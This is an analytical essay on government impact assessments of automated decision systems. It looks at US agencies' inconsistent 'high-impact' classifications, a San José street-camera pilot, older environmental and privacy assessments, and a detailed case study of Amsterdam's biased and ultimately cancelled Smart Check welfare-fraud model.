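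The definition depends on whether an output is "a principal basis" for a decision, and an agency can nearly always argue that it isn't. FedScoop reported that Homeland Security made this argument for ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that provides leads. The department reasoned that the tool outputs only addresses and so isn't a principal basis for significant decisions, but an address can determine whose home officers visit.

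Agencies also apply the category unevenly. The health department had placed just two of its nearly 450 uses in it, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The share was 23 per cent at Homeland Security, 36 per cent at Justice and 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs. Some of this gap must come from differences in their work, since Veterans Affairs lists a lot of software that helps doctors read scans. But the few uses that the health department had marked for extra scrutiny a year earlier were no longer in the category, including one that analysed data about the parents and guardians of children separated from their families.

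In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The immigration agency had classed its own CV-screening tool as high-impact before retiring it, but under this advice the next agency to buy one may face fewer requirements. A month later, by contrast, the Small Business Administration's inspector general told the agency, which had reported no high-impact uses, to classify such uses better (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026).

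An inspector general is a useful check because the agency that would have to do an assessment also decides whether one is needed. Das and colleagues want agencies to explain every move into or out of the category, including whether the system, the criteria or only the record changed. Each explanation would take a few sentences, and would be even more effective if someone outside the agency read it and could reject it.

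### Who or what changed the plan?

Even when a government changes course, it is hard to tell whether an assessment was the reason, as San José, California, shows. In 2023 the city invited companies to mount cameras on a municipal car and train software to recognise things in the street, including potholes, badly parked vehicles, tents and cars with people living in them. The Guardian reported on this in March 2024, and advocates feared that the city would use the software to move homeless people on. Residents also took part in a community assessment of the pilot. The city narrowed the project after the press coverage.

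San José could be counted as a success for assessments, but the newspaper coverage may explain the outcome instead. Officials may also have had other reasons, such as cost or poor results in testing. The order of events makes the press a strong candidate, but the assessment and the coverage may both have contributed. For example, residents who have already discussed the pilot can tell a city under public pressure which part of the project to give up, and a mayor might act on a critical assessment only after a journalist asks about it.

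Dated drafts would help show what prompted the proposal to remove the detection of homeless people. If city staff had proposed it before the article appeared, the assessment or their own doubts would explain it. If the first proposal came a week after the article, the article probably prompted it. Interviews are weaker evidence, because officials would rather say that they listened to residents than admit that they responded to embarrassing press coverage.

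Agencies could make such questions much easier to answer by saving the project plan before the assessment begins and recording what prompted each later change. Such a record would have shown why the Hurricane Score was retired.

### Older kinds of assessment

In the 1980s the political scientist Paul Culhane and his colleagues compared 239 forecasts from 29 American environmental impact statements with what happened after the projects went ahead. Only about 30 per cent were clearly close to the result. Few were plainly wrong, partly because so many were vague. A forecast of "some increase in traffic" is hard to refute, as is a forecast of "limited impact on claimants" in an assessment of an automated system.

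Inaccurate statements can still change decisions. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the US Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, Serge Taylor argued that the duty to write impact statements changed agencies from within. They had to hire environmental specialists to write the statements, and the specialists began to influence projects early in the design. Engineers had to listen because outside groups could challenge a weak statement in court. On this account, much of the benefit came from the new specialists and the threat of lawsuits, both of which would be missing if the existing project team just filled in a questionnaire by itself.

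Later reviews were less favourable. Matthew Cashmore and colleagues concluded in 2004 that environmental assessment had a fairly limited influence on whether projects got approval and how developers designed them. Assessment typically led to changes in a project rather than its cancellation. Such changes may still be worthwhile, as when a noise barrier reduces traffic noise for people living beside a road.

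Privacy assessments are a closer comparison because they deal with government data systems. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, compares two American departments that had to assess privacy under the same 2002 law and that both planned to put radio-readable chips in travel documents. The State Department paid little attention to the risk that strangers could read its new passports from a distance until it received more than 2,000 public comments, nearly all hostile. It then added shielding and a lock on the data. Homeland Security dealt with privacy earlier and more openly in its programme for foreign visitors. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed much of the difference to its privacy office, which had expert staff, some independence and a leader whom senior officials took seriously.

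Two programmes are too few to establish a general rule, and the departments differed in other ways. But both had the same legal duty, so the duty alone can't explain why one did better. Homeland Security, the department that did better, later published the uneven AI inventory described above, so an agency can also get worse at assessment.

None of these studies establishes that assessments left people or the environment better off. Environmental assessment duties applied to every federal agency at once, so researchers had no similar agencies without those duties for comparison.

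### The proposals nobody submits

Supporters of assessments can reasonably reply that assessments may have most of their effect before anyone writes them, by deterring bad proposals. A manager who knows that she would have to justify scoring claimants by nationality, in public and under her own name, may never suggest it. The published record would then contain mostly sound proposals that needed little change, and assessments would look useless because they had already deterred the bad ones.

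Environmental law offers some support. An American agency can avoid writing a full environmental impact statement if its project won't have significant effects, so agencies often add protections to a project until it falls below that threshold. The law professor Bradley Karkkainen has argued that this is one of the main benefits of the National Environmental Policy Act, although it doesn't show up in counts of full statements. But an agency that escapes a duty by relabeling a project does nothing to reduce its effects. The Energy Department reclassified its Copilot tools, presumably without changing them.

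Deterrence is a convenient explanation because it can account for any lack of visible results, so its supporters should have to measure it. Suppose departments come up with 100 ideas for automated systems a year. Before assessments become compulsory, managers drop 20 early on and launch 80. Afterwards, they drop 35, assess 65 and change 5 of those. The published assessments alone would show changes to 5 of 65 systems, or about 8 per cent. The larger effect, the 15 extra ideas that managers dropped, would not be recorded anywhere.

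To find out whether the duty to assess leads teams to abandon ideas, a government would have to record ideas when a team first asks for money or staff, before anyone decides whether an assessment is necessary. It would also need to know what sort of ideas were abandoned. The duty would have done good if 10 of 15 abandoned ideas were crude fraud scores, but harm if most were programs for paying people sooner. Independent reviewers could judge a sample of launched and abandoned ideas without knowing which were which.

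Comparing the years before and after a government introduces a duty to assess automated systems before use could mislead, because budgets and technology change too. The government could instead introduce the duty in a random half of its departments and extend it to the rest two years later. The departments still waiting would show how many proposed systems managers drop without the duty.

Canada could learn something sooner from its two rounds of assessment, one at the design stage and one before production. A system that scores just under 50 per cent does not need a person to make the final decision, so an unusual number of scores just below that line would suggest that teams were aiming for it. Comparing the two rounds would show whether a team made its system safer, for example by referring cases to an officer instead of suspending payments automatically, or only made it look safer by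 changing an answer from "yes" to "don't know". Because few assessments are published, researchers would do better to read each pair than to rely on statistics.

The staggered introduction could also test whether people are better off. Officials would investigate a random sample of decisions from both groups of departments and count the people who had wrongly lost money, including those who never appealed. The sample would have to cover systems that agencies had relabelled as low-risk. Otherwise, departments with the duty could improve their results by reclassifying their worst systems. None of the Canadian, Dutch or American studies attempted this, although Amsterdam compared outcomes when it piloted Smart Check, its welfare-fraud model.

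## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: a case where the checks were tried

Amsterdam built Smart Check, a program to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city began designing it in 2019, ran it on real applications in 2023 and then abandoned it. Few agencies have put a system through so many checks, and even fewer have let outsiders examine the results.

The outsiders were journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the data and sent back only the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the method and its weaknesses. The journalists had to trust the city's totals, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own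 earlier results.

### Choosing whom to investigate

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators if something looks wrong. Investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and payments may be delayed in the meantime. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, says in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

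Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial screening. The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find real problems in a larger share of them. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to repay it. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the project's purpose as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

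The model used 15 data points about an applicant's address, housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid details such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations using an explainable boosting machine, which learns how much each characteristic raises or lowers the score and adds up the contributions. An official can therefore see, for example, that several recent addresses raised a score. Smart Check labelled any application that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating.

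According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, after the model flagged an application, an enforcement officer checked whether it really needed investigating. If it did, a second officer investigated and gave advice, and an official from the income department made the decision. Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged. The city trained them to use the model's output and wrote instructions against automation bias. This was far better than giving an officer only a score and two buttons, although the first officer already knew that the model had flagged the file.

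### Reviewers approve, recipients object

The city carried out a data protection assessment, an assessment for AI systems and the Dutch human rights assessment known as the IAMA. It also consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project.

The Participation Council, whose 15 members include welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed the experiment. City staff first presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021. After two more meetings, the city had reduced the number of variables and dropped age, partly in response to the council's comments. But the council still wasn't convinced that recipients would benefit from the system at all. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate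 because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

That percentage isn't decisive, because Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud. Still, the council's concern about proportionality was reasonable, since the model would score every applicant to find a small minority. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed and thought its members feared another scandal like the one over childcare benefits.

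The city continued the project despite the council's request to stop. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, published on a municipal website, credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use but omits that request. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, which draws on 22 documents about three American cases, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that official records of consultation tend to omit demands not to deploy a system. The Amsterdam page fits that pattern, though it is only a short notice. The council's comments could change which variables the model used, but the council had no power to stop the project.

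Elected politicians had little say either. The city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt the council was being informed rather than asked.

### The first model and the choice of a fairness measure

The city tested its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In May 2022 the results showed that the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30 per cent more often than Dutch nationals. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality nearly twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the data had not prevented these disparities.

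These comparisons use the false positive share, the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags divided by the total number of people in the group. The city chose this measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The following numbers per 1,000 applicants come from percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for the first model.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
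|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Needed no investigation | 530 | 403 |

The false positive share is 137 ÷ 1,000, or 13.7 per cent, for Dutch applicants and 177 ÷ 1,000, or 17.7 per cent, for the others. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the gap of about 30 per cent. (Roughly half of the people in these figures needed investigating, far more than among ordinary applicants, so the model would not flag a third to a half of everyone in normal use.)

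Other measures calculated from the same table lead to different conclusions. The model was wrong about 40 per cent of the Dutch applicants it flagged and 33 per cent of the other applicants it flagged, so by this measure it treated Dutch people worse. Among applicants who needed no investigation, it flagged 26 per cent of the Dutch and 44 per cent of the others, a much wider gap than the one the city was trying to close.

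Closing the gap the city measured would still have left a gap among applicants who needed no investigation. Suppose the developers had reduced the number of wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants to 137 per 1,000, the same as for Dutch applicants. Only 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, so the model would still have flagged 34 per cent of them, compared with 26 per cent of the equivalent Dutch group. A non-Dutch applicant who had filled in her form correctly might reasonably call that unfair. If two groups really differ in the share of applications that need investigating, a model that makes any false flags can't equalise all these measures at once, so someone has to choose between them. In Amsterdam, the officials running the project made that choice.

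### Reweighting the data

The team then tried to remove the bias against people with a non-Western nationality by changing how much each past case counted in training. In an invented example, 60 of 100 past investigations of non-Western applicants found a problem, compared with 40 of 100 for Western applicants. The team could count each non-Western case with a problem as 0.83 of a case and each one without a problem as 1.25, and swap these weights for Western applicants. Cases with a problem would then make up half of each group's weighted total, so details that merely stand in for nationality would be less useful to the model for predicting problems.

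In the city's internal tests, the adjustment almost eliminated the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants, and the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and the city hadn't checked for bias related to whether applicants had children. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that the adjustment made this worse.

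Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials about this kind of problem. Even if migrants as a whole fared better, he wrote, the model might still treat migrant women unfairly, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and such effects would be hard to detect. He acknowledged that the city had used every tool that specialists in responsible AI recommend, but he thought the project was a bad idea because past data can't fairly predict what an individual will do.

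### What the live pilot found

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the Algorithm Register, although Lighthouse Reports says it ran from June to August. The model scored nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

Smart Check flagged more applications than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer. Investigations were about as likely to find a problem as before, so the city was investigating more people without getting better at choosing them. The model was also still biased, but in the opposite direction.

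| Who sorted the applications | Wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in testing | Men and people without Dutch nationality, especially those with a non-Western one |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women, Dutch nationals and applicants with children |

The model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, but with only 1,600 applications, the gap could be due to chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men, a rate 22 per cent higher would mean about 98 of the 800 women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 15 per cent of the time. With fewer wrong flags, a 22 per cent gap would be even more likely to arise by chance.

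The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports. More than half of the past cases used for training had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7 per cent of welfare recipients. The city could have fixed the problem by raising the threshold. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed, but part of the reversal may have come from how officers judged which flags were wrong. If they were quicker to find fault with foreign applicants, fewer flags against foreigners would count as mistakes, and the model would seem harder on the Dutch. The city admitted that its definition of "worth investigating" left room for interpretation.

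It is also unclear how directly the pilot compared the model with caseworkers. Pulitzer Center reports that an official reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' sorting, so its biases could not be compared with theirs during the pilot. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers relies on the caseworkers' results from before the pilot, and the applications may have changed since then.

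### Why the city stopped

De Koning said the team couldn't say definitely that the model did not discriminate, and some members were uneasy about testing it further on people who might be harmed by its mistakes. De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown so much bias. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

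The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The first figure is rough because existing staff did most of the work. If Smart Check had saved the €2.4 million a year that the city projected, it would have paid for itself in under three months. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for staff to contact the people the city was trying to reach.

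The register entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use. But it still lists as an advantage that the model can assess applications better than staff, and it leaves out the pilot's results. This could easily mislead another city looking for a model to copy.

### Did the safeguards work?

On a favourable reading, the checks worked. Amsterdam set out what Smart Check had to achieve, tested it on a limited number of people, and stopped when it failed, so the system never went into general use. Robodebt, by contrast, ran for more than four years after lawyers first doubted its legality. Amsterdam also helped journalists find faults that its own analysis had missed.

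Some checks had much more effect than others. The outside reviewers approved the project, and the written assessments didn't stop it. The first bias test led the team to change the model, and the city cancelled the project because of the pilot's results. This suggests that an agency learns more from running a model on new cases than from asking experts whether the plan is sound, though the team may have run those tests partly because of the assessments. Requiring an official to confirm each flag didn't prevent the problem either, because clearing individual cases doesn't change the model.

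Political pressure also played a part. Lighthouse Reports describes it mounting before the cancellation, and Groot Wassink knew that other parties would have criticised him for continuing. Reporters were following the project too. A city with a less hostile council and no journalists asking for data might have granted de Koning his 12 months on the same results.

The unfavourable reading is that the Participation Council had been right to oppose the pilot 20 months earlier. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said that the risk of a discriminatory computer system was one of the group's reasons. If the city had listened in March 2022, it would have avoided much of the cost, and nobody would have been investigated because of an experimental score. Recipients also had more pressing problems, such as benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an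 algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

The pilot supports the council's fear of bias, though the sample was small. It isn't evidence for or against the council's main objection, that scoring every applicant to catch a few interferes too much with people's rights. Amnesty International shares that objection and goes further, wanting a ban on government risk profiling, as van Trigt reports in *Amnesty International* (2026). Someone who thinks such scoring is acceptable in principle can point out that the city tried only two versions of one model, set the threshold badly and stopped early, so the pilot's failure can't show that a fair version is impossible.

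The case also leaves the third safeguard, the right to challenge, largely untested. A flag led to an investigation rather than a decision, so an applicant would normally have had nothing to appeal until the city refused her application or reduced her payment. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam, worried that officials would "hide themselves behind digital walls" when people tried to correct a mistake.

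### Back to the caseworkers

When Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check, the sorting went back to caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, thought the city was avoiding a decision, since the human process had many of the faults that critics saw in the software. Van der Vliet agreed that the old system discriminated and said her group had always maintained this.

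The project at least measured the caseworkers' bias, which agencies rarely do. The city promised a report on this bias but had postponed it several times by the time the journalists published in June 2025. In a 2024 draft letter to councillors, the city listed its measures to prevent bias in welfare decisions. It said that a second person checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city doesn't ask applicants about their religion or origins. The draft's only mention of the analysis planned after the Smart Check pilot is a note that a reference to it might still be added.

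None of the listed measures directly addresses the bias the city had found. The second person checks the decision on an application, but the bias arose earlier, when a caseworker chose whom to investigate. Not asking about origins may remove a temptation, but it also makes unequal treatment harder to detect. The city could have kept counting wrong flags by group for the caseworkers, as it had for the model, and shown the caseworkers the results.
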